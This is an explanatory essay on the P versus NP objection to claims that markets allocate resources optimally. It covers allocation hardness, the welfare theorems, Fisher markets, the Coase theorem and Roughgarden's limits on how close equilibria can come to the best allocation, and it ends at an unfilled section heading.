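# Can markets solve coordination problems that are computationally hard? The P versus NP objection to claims of market optimality

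## Allocation problems, market prices and computational hardness

The P versus NP objection is an argument against the view that markets allocate resources as well as anyone could. According to the objection, finding the best allocation can take more computation than any computer, firm or government could finish, so neither a market nor a central planner is guaranteed to find it. The name refers to the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

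The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study talk *Can Complexity Theory Ratify the Invisible Hand of the Market?* traces the claim of market optimality to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that an "invisible hand" leads self-interested traders to serve ends they never intended. Léon Walras formalized the idea in 1874 with his notion of market equilibrium, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem about such equilibria in 1954.

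### The allocation problem

The allocation problem is to decide who gets which goods, or who does which jobs, so that total value is as high as possible. Suppose five parties are sharing 30 indivisible items, such as houses or radio licences. Each item can go to any of the five, so there are 5³⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁰) possible allocations. A computer that examined a billion allocations every second would need about 30,000 years to check them all.

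A large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard. Thirty names can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, yet a computer can alphabetize them with about 120 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a vast number of orders. Some allocation problems are just as easy. If each party values a bundle at the sum of its values for the separate items, the best allocation gives every item to whoever values it most, and finding it means looking at 150 numbers. Linear programmes, which have a linear goal and linear constraints, often have infinitely many feasible plans, but fast algorithms can solve them too.

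Allocation becomes harder when items are worth more or less together than separately. A landing slot at one airport may be useless to an airline without a matching slot at another. Who should get one item then depends on who gets the others, so the shortcut of allocating items one at a time no longer works.

### Welfare, Pareto efficiency and clearing prices

Welfare is the sum of the values that all parties place on what they receive. An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The allocation with the highest welfare is always Pareto efficient, since any change that helped one party and hurt nobody would raise the sum. But a Pareto efficient allocation may not have the highest welfare. Suppose Ann owns a painting that she values at £10 and Ben values at £100. If Ben has no way to pay her, leaving the painting with Ann is Pareto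 efficient, although welfare is a tenth of what it could be. If Ben can pay, a sale at any price between £10 and £100 makes both of them better off, so leaving the painting with Ann is no longer Pareto efficient.

Clearing prices, also called a competitive equilibrium, are prices at which everyone buys what they most want and supply equals demand. If one painting is for sale and two buyers value it at £100 and £70, any price between those figures clears the market. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives a short proof that an allocation at clearing prices always has the highest possible welfare, a result that economists call the First Welfare Theorem. At clearing prices, each party's value for its bundle minus the bundle's price is at least as high as the same difference for the bundle it would get under any rival allocation. The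 same inequality therefore holds when these differences are summed over all parties. The bundles in the market allocation have a total price equal to that of all the items, because every item sells. The rival bundles cost no more than that in total, because no item can go to two parties. The market allocation's welfare must therefore be at least as high as the rival's.

The proof does not show whether clearing prices exist or how to find them. Roughgarden notes that they exist under fairly mild conditions for divisible goods such as milk or wheat, but they may not exist for indivisible goods such as houses or spectrum licences.

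### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. In polynomial time, the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, the number of steps grows as a formula with n in the exponent, such as 2ⁿ. The table gives running times on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The last column applies to a search through every way of dividing n items among five parties.

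| n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | 5ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second | 30,000 years |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 0.13 milliseconds | 13 days | 3 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 4 × 10¹³ years | 2.5 × 10⁵³ years |

A machine a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many items in the same time with an n³ algorithm, but only ten more with a 2ⁿ algorithm.

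Treating "polynomial" as "fast" is a rough convention, since an algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists other reasonable definitions, including ones that allow randomness or require an algorithm to succeed only on most inputs. He grants many of these suit particular applications better, but thinks each leads to a question roughly as hard as P versus NP.

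### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a yes answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The allocation problem becomes a yes-or-no problem when we ask whether some allocation has welfare of at least W. It is in NP because the allocation itself is the evidence, and checking it means adding up a few values.

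Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024), in *How General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods Obtains at the Cost*, point out that optimising amounts to answering a series of such questions with a rising target, and that the final "no", which means nothing higher is possible, may be very hard to prove. Someone could find the best allocation and have no practical way of knowing it was the best. For smooth functions, by contrast, calculus provides a test for an optimum.

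A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300.

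A reduction that Roughgarden gives for a mirror image of this problem turns the search for friends into an auction. The auction has one item for every pair of users who are not friends. Each user is a bidder who values the complete set of items bearing their name at 1, and anything less at 0. Two users who are not friends both need the item that bears their two names, so the auction can satisfy at most one of them. Any set of satisfied bidders is therefore a group of mutual friends, and the highest possible welfare is the size of the largest such group. A fast algorithm for the allocation problem would find the 300 friends, if they exist. Since the friends problem is as hard as anything in NP, so is the allocation problem, even when each bidder wants only one particular bundle.

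Thousands of practical problems translate into one another in this way, including airline scheduling, chip layout and box packing. A fast algorithm for any one of them could therefore be used to solve all the others quickly.

Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such algorithm exists. In William Gasarch's polls, the share of respondents who said P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012. In the poll he published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019, it was 88% of 124 respondents, and 99% of those he knew to have thought seriously about the problem. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity gives the usual intuition: if P equalled NP, some algorithm could find a needle in a haystack with almost no structure to guide the search, which seems too good to be true. He adds that this is not a proof, because a proof would have to rule out every efficient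 algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined.

Whether P equals NP is still open, and opinion shifts a little. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long some of these problems must take to solve, then raised it a point when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

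### Convex and non-convex problems

Indivisible goods are one case of a wider difficulty that economists call non-convexity. A problem is convex if any mix of two feasible plans is also feasible. Fixed costs violate this condition. Suppose a workshop costs £100 to open and £1 for each unit it makes, up to 100 units. It can stay shut and spend nothing, or it can spend £200 and make 100 units. The halfway mix would be to spend £100 and make 50 units, but this isn't feasible because making 50 units costs £150.

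Suppose buyers want 50 units from such a workshop at any price up to £4. No price then makes supply equal demand. Below £2 a unit, the workshop loses money at any output and stays shut. Above £2, its profit is highest if it makes all 100 units, and at exactly £2 it breaks even by making either 100 or none. Yet opening the workshop to make 50 units would cost £150 and give the buyers £200 of value.

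Fixed costs also mean that improving a plan by small steps can fail to find the best one. Two such workshops making 50 units each cost £300 in total. Moving one unit from one to the other saves nothing, so the plan appears optimal, but moving all 50 and closing a workshop saves £100. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change improves is the best plan. With n workshops, there are 2ⁿ combinations of open and closed workshops to consider.

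A shopper can face the same problem on a small scale. In an example from Bossaerts and colleagues, a consumer has £2.80 to spend on a trip priced at £0.40, a laptop at £1.20 and a handbag at £1.60, which are worth £1.20, £2.40 and £3.00 to him. If he buys in order of value for money, he gets the trip and the laptop, for a total value of £4.80 including his £1.20 of leftover cash. The laptop and the handbag together would have given him £5.40. If he could buy part of a handbag, buying in order of value for money would give him the most value possible. With whole goods only, his budget problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. He can try every combination of three goods, but NP-hardness concerns what happens as the number of goods grows.

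An NP-hard problem can still have useful approximate solutions. For the knapsack problem, a slightly more careful version of buying by value for money guarantees at least 50% of the best possible value. The fraction of the best value that an algorithm guarantees on every input is called its approximation ratio. A heuristic is a procedure that often gives good answers but does not guarantee the best one.

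### PPAD and the search for prices

In convex economies, theorems guarantee that clearing prices exist under mild conditions. Finding them can still be slow, but NP-hardness is the wrong measure of that difficulty because a solution always exists. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for a family of such searches, where a solution is guaranteed but may be hard to find. These searches are like a walk through a building with 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one door in and at most one door out. A visitor starts in a room with no door in and keeps walking. She can never return to a room she has already visited, because that room would need another door in. The number of rooms is finite, so her walk must end in a room with no door out. She can find each next room quickly, but the walk may pass through most of the building, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

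According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), PPAD is the right class for studying how hard clearing prices are to compute, and for some standard markets in divisible goods the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any in the class. Small changes to a market can greatly change how hard the problem is. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (Lock, Qiu and Teytelboym, 2024) studies buyers who each want one house and hold some money. Finding clearing prices is PPAD-complete when a buyer's wealth can affect how much they would pay for a house. When satisfaction rises linearly with money, the Hungarian algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, even though houses are still indivisible.

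If P = NP, every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, because its solutions are quick to check. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that any PPAD problem is hard. The evidence that they are hard comes partly from cryptographic assumptions, which Roughgarden reviews and which are stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Three claims about efficient markets

People who call markets efficient may mean that trading leads to an efficient allocation, that prices reflect all available information, or that markets do better than alternatives such as a planning office, a queue or a lottery. Each of these claims can be true without the others, though they are easily confused. For example, a share price could reflect all available information about a company whose factories are in the wrong places. A market could also fall well short of the best allocation and still do better than every planner has done.

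The P versus NP objection applies most directly to the claim about allocation. By the First Welfare Theorem, a market that reached clearing prices would have solved the allocation problem. If that problem is NP-hard, P ≠ NP, and a market is a computation of feasible size, then no market can solve it quickly in every case. In some cases, clearing prices will not exist or trading will not reach them in time. The weaker claim that markets come close to the best allocation needs separate treatment, because only some NP-hard problems are easy to solve approximately.

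The claim about information depends on how hard it is for traders to find patterns in past prices. A pattern may be very hard to find even if it is easy to confirm once somebody points to it. Such a pattern could remain in public data for years without any trader profiting from it, and prices would fail to reflect it. This argument does not depend on whether the market allocates goods well.

The objection is weakest, on its own, when used to compare markets with other systems. NP-hardness limits a planning ministry's computers exactly as it limits a trading floor, so it cannot show which system is better. Neither side can argue that its preferred system would find the optimum, so they have to argue about which one gives better answers to the problems real economies produce, with the information each can gather and at what cost.

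## The case that markets come close to the best allocation

Economists have made several different arguments for markets. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that trading at clearing prices leads to a Pareto efficient allocation under certain conditions. Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient deal whatever the law says about who must compensate whom. Harold Demsetz thought a market only has to do better than the institutions that could actually replace it. None of these arguments depends on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all available information.

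### The welfare theorems

The previous section proved the First Welfare Theorem for parties who can keep any money they do not spend. In that setting, clearing prices give the highest possible sum of values. The general version, which Arrow and Debreu proved independently in 1951, does not add up different people's values, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that any allocation at clearing prices is Pareto efficient.

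The theorem requires complete markets, in which everything people care about has a price, including goods to be delivered next year or only if some event happens. Buyers and sellers must be price-takers, meaning they treat prices as beyond their control. There must be no externalities, so each person's satisfaction depends only on their own bundle of goods, and nobody's production harms or helps anyone else's. People must also know what they are buying, and whatever bundle they have, there must be a slightly different one they would prefer.

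To see why the theorem holds, suppose another feasible allocation made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, because otherwise they could have afforded something they liked more. Together, the new bundles cost more than everyone's combined income. But all income comes from selling what people own and from firms' profits, so the economy could supply these bundles only if firms made higher profits at the same prices, which is impossible because they already make as much profit as they can.

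Like the simpler proof, this one takes the clearing prices as given.

A market that violates one of the conditions can do badly. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) studies status goods, which people enjoy less when others own them too. Suppose ten buyers with equal budgets share one unit of such a good, and each values a share at the square of its size. In the only equilibrium, each buys a tenth, which is worth 1/100 to them, so total welfare is 1/10. If one buyer had the whole unit, total welfare would be 1. A raffle for the whole unit would give each buyer an expected value of 1/10, which is also better than the 1/100 they get from the market.

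The Second Welfare Theorem is a partial converse. It implies that a government can reach any Pareto efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade at market-clearing prices. The theorem requires the earlier conditions plus convexity in both production and preferences. Preferences are convex when people like a mix of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one.

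Without convexity, as with the workshop in the previous section, there may be no prices that lead to the efficient plan. Redistributing wealth does not change that. Harold Hotelling raised a similar problem in 1938. He agreed that goods should sell for the cost of making one more unit, but pointed out that some worthwhile projects could never recover their fixed costs at that price.

The redistribution is also difficult in practice because it has to use lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on anything people can change. A government that bases transfers on income changes how much people choose to earn.

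### Markets whose clearing prices are easy to compute

In some markets, a computer can find the clearing prices quickly. Irving Fisher described a simple example in 1891. Each buyer spends a fixed budget, which is worthless outside the market, on divisible goods in fixed supply. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed how to find the equilibrium by solving a single convex optimization problem.

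Let B be a buyer's budget and u the total value of what she receives. The Eisenberg–Gale problem is to divide the goods to maximize the sum of B × log u over all buyers. This is equivalent to maximizing Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the buyers' values weighted by their budgets. Nash welfare differs from welfare measured as the sum of values.

Suppose there are two goods, with one unit of each, and two buyers with the following budgets and values. The last two columns show what happens at the clearing price of £15 for each good.

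| | Budget | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Share received | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | £10 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 of good 1 | 4/3 |
| Buyer 2 | £20 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 of good 1, all of good 2 | 4/3 |

Buyer 1 gets twice as much value per pound from good 1, so she spends her whole £10 on two thirds of it. Buyer 2 gets the same value per pound from either good, so he can spend £5 on the rest of good 1 and £15 on good 2, which uses up his budget and leaves nothing unsold. Other prices would not clear the market. If good 1 cost £20 and good 2 cost £10, for example, buyer 2 would want two units of good 2, but there is only one.

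The Eisenberg–Gale problem has the same solution. Suppose buyer 1 gets a share x of good 1 and buyer 2 gets everything else. Their total values are 2x and 2 − x, so the problem is to maximize 10 log(2x) + 20 log(2 − x). The maximum occurs when 10/x = 20/(2 − x), which gives x = 2/3.

The price of a good is the rate at which this maximum would rise if there were slightly more of it. Giving buyer 1 a little more of good 1 raises the total at a rate of 10 × 2 ÷ (4/3), or 15 per unit. Giving buyer 2 a little more of good 2 raises it at a rate of 20 × 1 ÷ (4/3), which is also 15. Good 2 would add only 7.5 per unit if it went to buyer 1, so she gets none of it. Xu and colleagues prove that whenever values are linear, the solutions of the problem are exactly the equilibria, and there is only one set of clearing prices.

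The market allocation in this example is Pareto efficient, but it does not maximize the sum of values. That sum is 8/3, or 89% of the maximum of 3, which would be reached if buyer 1 received all of good 1. The percentage depends on the scale of each buyer's values. If buyer 1 valued the goods at 200 and 100 per unit, prices and purchases would stay the same, but the market would achieve only about 45% of the maximum. The market falls short because budgets are fixed. Buyer 1 may want the rest of good 1 far more than buyer 2 does, but she has no money left to buy it.

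Computing the equilibrium takes polynomial time. Xu and colleagues describe an algorithm by James Orlin whose number of steps grows as N⁴ log N, where N is the number of buyers plus the number of goods. For N = 100, that is roughly half a billion steps, ignoring a constant factor.

The method also works for other kinds of values. According to *New Convex Programs for Fisher's Market Model and its Generalizations* (2016), it covers goods useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Although such goods are worth more together, they don't make the problem hard, because they are divisible and the problem stays convex. *A Rational Convex Program for Linear Arrow-Debreu Markets* (2013) gives a convex problem for markets in which people have linear values and arrive with goods to sell instead of fixed budgets.

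Buyers can also reach the equilibrium without anyone solving the convex problem. In a process called proportional response, each buyer bids on every good, and each good is split in proportion to the bids. In the next round, buyers divide their budgets in proportion to the value they just got from each good. If both buyers in the example start by splitting their money equally, buyer 1 bids £5 on good 1 in the first round, £6.67 in the second and £7.62 in the third, moving towards the £10 she spends in equilibrium. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, note that with linear values the remaining error after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T.

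Tao and Zheng also prove that markets can come close to the best allocation of public goods, such as parks, which everyone shares. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person pays a personal price for each public good, and at those prices everyone wants the same amounts. If people's values are concave, meaning that extra units of a good never become more valuable as a person gets more of it, the equilibrium achieves at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 69%, of the highest possible Nash welfare. In some cases it achieves no more than that. The result extends an earlier one for Fisher markets. However, the guarantee applies only once the economy is in equilibrium, and personal prices give people a reason to understate how much they want a park.

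### The Coase theorem

The First Welfare Theorem does not hold when there are externalities, but bargaining may be able to deal with them. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three steers destroy 6 tons. The crops are worth $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage a year.

Suppose the third steer would earn the cattle-raiser $2 and do $3 of damage. If he has to pay for the damage, he will not keep it. If he does not have to pay, the farmer can offer him something between $2 and $3 to give it up, and both will be better off. If the steer would earn $4, the cattle-raiser will keep it in either case. The law therefore affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

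Bargaining can also improve on simple compensation. In another of Coase's examples, a field produces $12 of crops and costs $10 to farm. If cattle destroy $3 of the crop and the cattle-raiser pays for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and has no reason to stop. But he is spending $10 to produce $9 of usable crops. The cattle-raiser could pay him $2.50 to leave the field empty, and each would gain 50 cents.

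The general result, now known as the Coase theorem, is that if rights are clear and bargaining is free, the parties will reach an efficient deal regardless of who holds the rights at the start. Coase called free bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find someone to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than the parties would gain from the deal, they will not make it, and the initial legal rights will determine what happens. Cheaper bargaining, perhaps through AI agents that negotiate for their owners, would make more deals worthwhile.

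### The claim that markets beat the alternatives

Coase himself argued for markets by comparing them with the alternatives. He wrote that a pricing system moves resources to where they produce the most value and "does so at less cost than alternative systems", but he didn't estimate how close the result comes to the best possible allocation. He believed economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but thought regulation could work better than the market for problems like smoke, where a very large number of people would otherwise have to bargain.

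Coase also showed that correcting a market can make things worse. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and the government charges the factory a tax equal to the damage. If a filter is available for $90, the factory will install it. But if the residents could have avoided the damage by moving, at a cost of $40, the tax has wasted $50. Setting the right tax would require detailed knowledge of what each person wants, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect it. Friedrich Hayek had earlier made a similar point about the scattered knowledge that planners lack.

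Demsetz turned the comparison into a general rule in 1969. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, describes his criticism of a 1962 paper by Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, partly because inventors could not insure against failure, and concluded that government or another non-profit body should pay for research. Demsetz replied that studying private firms alone could not show that government would do better. Officials also avoid risk, and politicians worry about losing elections.

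He also denied that missing insurance markets were evidence of inefficiency. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and nobody calls that inefficient. If running a market for some kind of insurance costs more than people would gain from it, the economy is better off without that market.

The same reasoning applies to computation. If finding a better allocation would take more resources than the improvement is worth, stopping early is sensible, and the P versus NP objection does not show that the market has failed. But if every shortfall is justified by the resources it saved, then any market outcome is efficient by definition, and so is any outcome of central planning. The claim that markets do better than the alternatives is meaningful only if someone names an alternative and compares the results.

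Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz made such a comparison in theory in 1986. They proved that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, a government that knows no more than private traders can usually find taxes or subsidies that make some people better off and nobody worse off. An alcohol tax, for example, might reduce car accidents enough to benefit everyone. This result meets Demsetz's demand for equal information, but it does not show that a real government would choose the right taxes, which he doubted.

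### What each argument assumes about computation

The welfare theorems assume that every buyer finds the best bundle they can afford and that every firm finds its most profitable plan. When goods are divisible and values are linear, a buyer only has to compare the value of each good per pound spent, but when goods are indivisible, finding the best bundle can mean solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

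Complete markets add to the difficulty because they need a price for each good in every possible combination of events. If 30 events may or may not happen, there are about a billion combinations, and traders would have to plan across the prices in all of them.

The theorems also leave open who computes the prices. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding exact clearing prices in a general Arrow–Debreu market with concave values belongs to a class called FIXP. Problems in this class amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function, meaning a point that the function leaves unchanged. Clearing prices, for instance, are a fixed point of a rule that raises the price of scarce goods and lowers the price of unsold ones. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in FIXP or in PPAD, the corresponding class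 for approximate fixed points. The Eisenberg–Gale result avoids this difficulty only for the markets it covers. With indivisible goods, clearing prices may not exist unless the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another.

The Coase theorem assumes that the parties can identify an efficient deal. A farmer and a cattle-raiser can do this by comparing a few herd sizes. But if hundreds of landowners hold rights that are valuable only in certain combinations, finding the best deal is the NP-hard allocation problem. Coase's list of bargaining costs includes finding partners and writing contracts, but not calculating which deal is best. If "free bargaining" includes an unlimited ability to calculate, the theorem assumes that the difficulty raised by the P versus NP objection doesn't exist. Otherwise, the parties may stop at a deal that is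 better than where they started but well short of the best.

The comparative claim is that a market's traders, with the computing power and information they have, do better than a planner or regulator would with theirs. This could be true even if nobody finds the optimum and the market achieves only a small fraction of the highest possible welfare.

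## The objection that markets are only heuristics for a problem too hard to solve

Some computer scientists argue that no market can reliably find an outcome that computers cannot find. Christos Papadimitriou, who introduced the class PPAD, says in Pacific Standard's *Could Economics Benefit From Computer Science Thinking?* that he does not expect a large market to reach a stable, Pareto efficient outcome "because you can't expect a computer to get there". Kamal Jain, who worked at Microsoft Research, similarly argued that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either.

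In a Larry Hardesty article quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Constantinos Daskalakis draws a similar conclusion about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Daskalakis proved that computing one is intractable even with three players, and he thinks real markets have probably not reached one.

These arguments are about finding an equilibrium. A broader version, common on internet forums, is about the allocation problem itself:

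1. A market is a process that people and machines carry out.
2. If P ≠ NP, no such process can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a feasible amount of time.
3. The general allocation problem is NP-hard.
4. So if P ≠ NP, no market can find the best allocation in a feasible amount of time in every case.

If this is right, a market is a heuristic, and so is a central planner's computer.

### Whether the limits on computers apply to markets

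People and machines carry out the work of a market, and having billions of people think at the same time does little to overcome the limits a single computer faces, though a defender of markets could doubt this. If a search takes twice as long for every extra item, eight billion people splitting it perfectly could handle only about 33 more items than one person could in the same time, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. That makes little difference in an economy with millions of goods.

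Traders also start each day with most of yesterday's allocation in place, and they only have to adjust it when something changes. But if finding the right adjustment were always quick, solving the whole problem would be quick too. A computer could start with one bidder, add the others one at a time and adjust the best allocation after each arrival. With 1,000 bidders, that would take only 999 quick adjustments. So if P ≠ NP, there must be cases in which traders have the best allocation, one more bidder arrives, and nobody can quickly work out the new best one.

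There is no sign that human judgement can reliably solve large NP-hard problems that computers cannot. Most computer scientists assume that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, without an enormous slowdown. Quantum computers may be an exception, but nobody knows how to solve NP-hard problems quickly with them either.

A more important limit is that the argument is about solving every case. Ben Golub, an economist then at Harvard, told Pacific Standard that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that real markets may be set up, deliberately or not, in ways that make their problems easier. If so, the argument would still be valid, but the hard cases might rarely come up.

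### Why the allocation problem is NP-hard

The friends auction described earlier proves the third premise. Computer scientists usually describe such auctions with a graph, which is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). In the friends auction, each vertex is a user, and an edge joins any two users who are not friends. The users are the bidders and the edges are the items. Each bidder values the complete set of edges touching their vertex at £1 and anything less at nothing. The highest possible welfare, in pounds, is therefore the size of the largest independent set (a group of vertices with no edges between them).

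A ring of five vertices gives the following auction, in which each bidder shares one item with each neighbour.

| Bidder | Bundle worth £1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and E |
| 2 | A and B |
| 3 | B and C |
| 4 | C and D |
| 5 | D and E |

The auctioneer can satisfy bidders 1 and 3, which uses A, E, B and C and leaves D unallocated. Satisfying three bidders would take six items, and there are only five, so the highest possible welfare is £2.

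This case is easy, and so is any auction in which each bidder wants one particular bundle of at most two items. A polynomial-time algorithm for matching people into pairs can solve those. The problem becomes NP-hard once bidders want bundles of three items. It is just as hard if everyone knows everyone else's values, so the difficulty doesn't come from secrecy or dishonesty.

### Whether a market could still come close

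A market that always achieved 99% of the highest possible welfare would satisfy most defenders of markets, and NP-hardness alone does not rule that out. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but for any percentage below 100, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees at least that percentage of the best value. To refute the claim that markets are near-optimal, a critic needs an inapproximability result, which is a proof that guaranteeing even a certain fraction of the best value is NP-hard.

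The best allocation in the auctions just described is very hard even to approximate. In a graph with n vertices, any single vertex is an independent set, so picking one guarantees at least 1/n of the largest possible size. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more, and David Zuckerman later showed that this result needs only the assumption that P ≠ NP. More precisely, guaranteeing a fraction of 1/n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε above zero.

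The auction's welfare equals the size of the independent set, so the same limit applies to welfare. The graph has one edge for each of the auction's m items, and a graph with n vertices has fewer than n²/2 edges, so n is larger than √m. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee much more than 1/√m of the highest possible welfare. For 10,000 items, that fraction is 1%.

A simple algorithm roughly matches this limit. It ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle, then goes down the list and accepts each bid whose items are all still available. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham proved that it guarantees at least 1/√m of the best welfare.

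If P ≠ NP and bidders can want large bundles, a market cannot guarantee an allocation close to the best one in every case. It might still come close in most cases, or in every case where goods are not worth much more together than apart.

### Why equilibria do not escape the limit

These results are about algorithms. *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that a market in equilibrium generally doesn't contain a solution that no fast algorithm could find, even though equilibria can themselves be hard to compute. The proof uses an equilibrium as a piece of evidence.

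Suppose every equilibrium of some auction achieved more than half of the highest possible welfare, and we know only that this maximum is either at least £100 or at most £50. A sceptic who is shown an equilibrium can confirm that no bidder could gain by bidding differently, then add up the welfare. If the total is more than £50, the maximum must be at least £100. If the total is £50 or less, the maximum is below £100, so it must be at most £50.

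The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof of the answer in either case. When welfare can reach £100, an allocation that reaches it is already a short proof. But most theorists believe that NP-hard problems do not always have short proofs of their "no" answers. This assumption, written NP ≠ coNP, is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it is true, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, no auction of this kind can guarantee more than half of the best welfare at every equilibrium.

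Roughgarden points out in *Complexity-Theoretic Barriers in Economics* that the argument requires only that an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Both conditions take some work to establish for auctions. In many auctions the only equilibria are mixed, meaning that bidders choose their bids at random with certain probabilities. John Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but such an equilibrium may involve too many different bids for anyone to write down.

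Roughgarden solves this problem with a theorem by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta. In a game with n players who each have N possible bids, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of about 12n² ln(n²N)/ε² bids. "Approximate" means nobody could gain more than a fraction ε of the largest possible payoff by switching. The list stays short even when N is huge, because its length depends on N only through a logarithm. If an auction sells 50 items separately and allows 100 bids on each, a player has 100⁵⁰ possible combinations of bids, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 230.

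Roughgarden calls an auction simple if it has few enough possible bids for this method to work. Auctions that sell each item separately are simple, but an auction where bidders report a value for every possible bundle is not, because 50 items form about 10¹⁵ bundles and each bidder can report any combination of values for them.

The table shows the fraction of the highest possible welfare that these auctions can guarantee at every approximate equilibrium when there are m items. The entries with 1/√m are approximate.

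| Bidders' values | Upper limit on any simple auction's guarantee | Best guarantee Roughgarden lists |
|---|---|---|
| General: items may be worth more together | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Subadditive: two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | 50% | 50% |
| XOS: a bundle has several possible uses, items' values add up within each use, and the bidder picks the best one | 63% | 63% |
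| Submodular: an extra item is worth less to a bidder who already has more | 82% | 63% |

The limits in the table come from counting the messages that bidders with private values would have to exchange, so none of them depends on P ≠ NP. For example, n bidders with subadditive values may need to exchange an exponential number of bits to tell whether the highest welfare is 2n or n + 1, even if every bidder has unlimited computing power.

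When each bidder wants one particular bundle, the bidder can name it in a short message, so communication is not the obstacle. For these auctions, Roughgarden instead uses computational hardness to prove a limit of about 1/√m. He assumes that a bidder can quickly find a nearly best response to the other bids, and that coNP is not contained in the class MA, which is slightly stronger than assuming NP ≠ coNP.

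The results support auction designers' rule of thumb, used for about 25 years, that selling items separately works well only without strong synergies between them, like the one between an airline's matching landing slots. Without such synergies, separate sales can do fairly well. Roughgarden's *Near-Optimal Equilibria* presents a theorem by Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos about selling all items at the same time, each to its highest bidder. If bidders' values are submodular and independent of each other, every equilibrium achieves on average at least 63% of the highest possible welfare, even when bidders don't know each other's values.

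Roughgarden's argument also applies outside auctions. Drivers who choose their own fastest route slow down everyone else, and a city might try to fix this with tolls. Tolls change which routes drivers prefer, but they don't make it easier to find the routes with the lowest total delay. If getting within a certain factor of the lowest delay is NP-hard, then under similar assumptions no toll scheme that a computer can work out quickly will guarantee equilibria within that factor.

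These limits can be avoided, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Roughgarden notes in his Barbados lectures, published as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), that an equilibrium can achieve the highest possible welfare if bidders report a value for every bundle and the auctioneer computes the best allocation. But then the auctioneer has to solve the NP-hard problem. When items sell separately to the highest bidder, any equilibrium without random bids also has the highest possible welfare, but such equilibria are guaranteed to exist only for very special kinds of values.

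The limits also apply to approximate equilibria, so exact ones could in principle do better. Roughgarden thinks this hardly matters in practice. He knows of no natural game where the two differ sharply, and a guarantee that disappeared when bidders made tiny mistakes would be of little use.

A real market may never reach equilibrium, but the inapproximability result for algorithms still applies to it in the worst case, because any allocation that traders reach in a feasible time is the result of a feasible process.

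### Markets as local search

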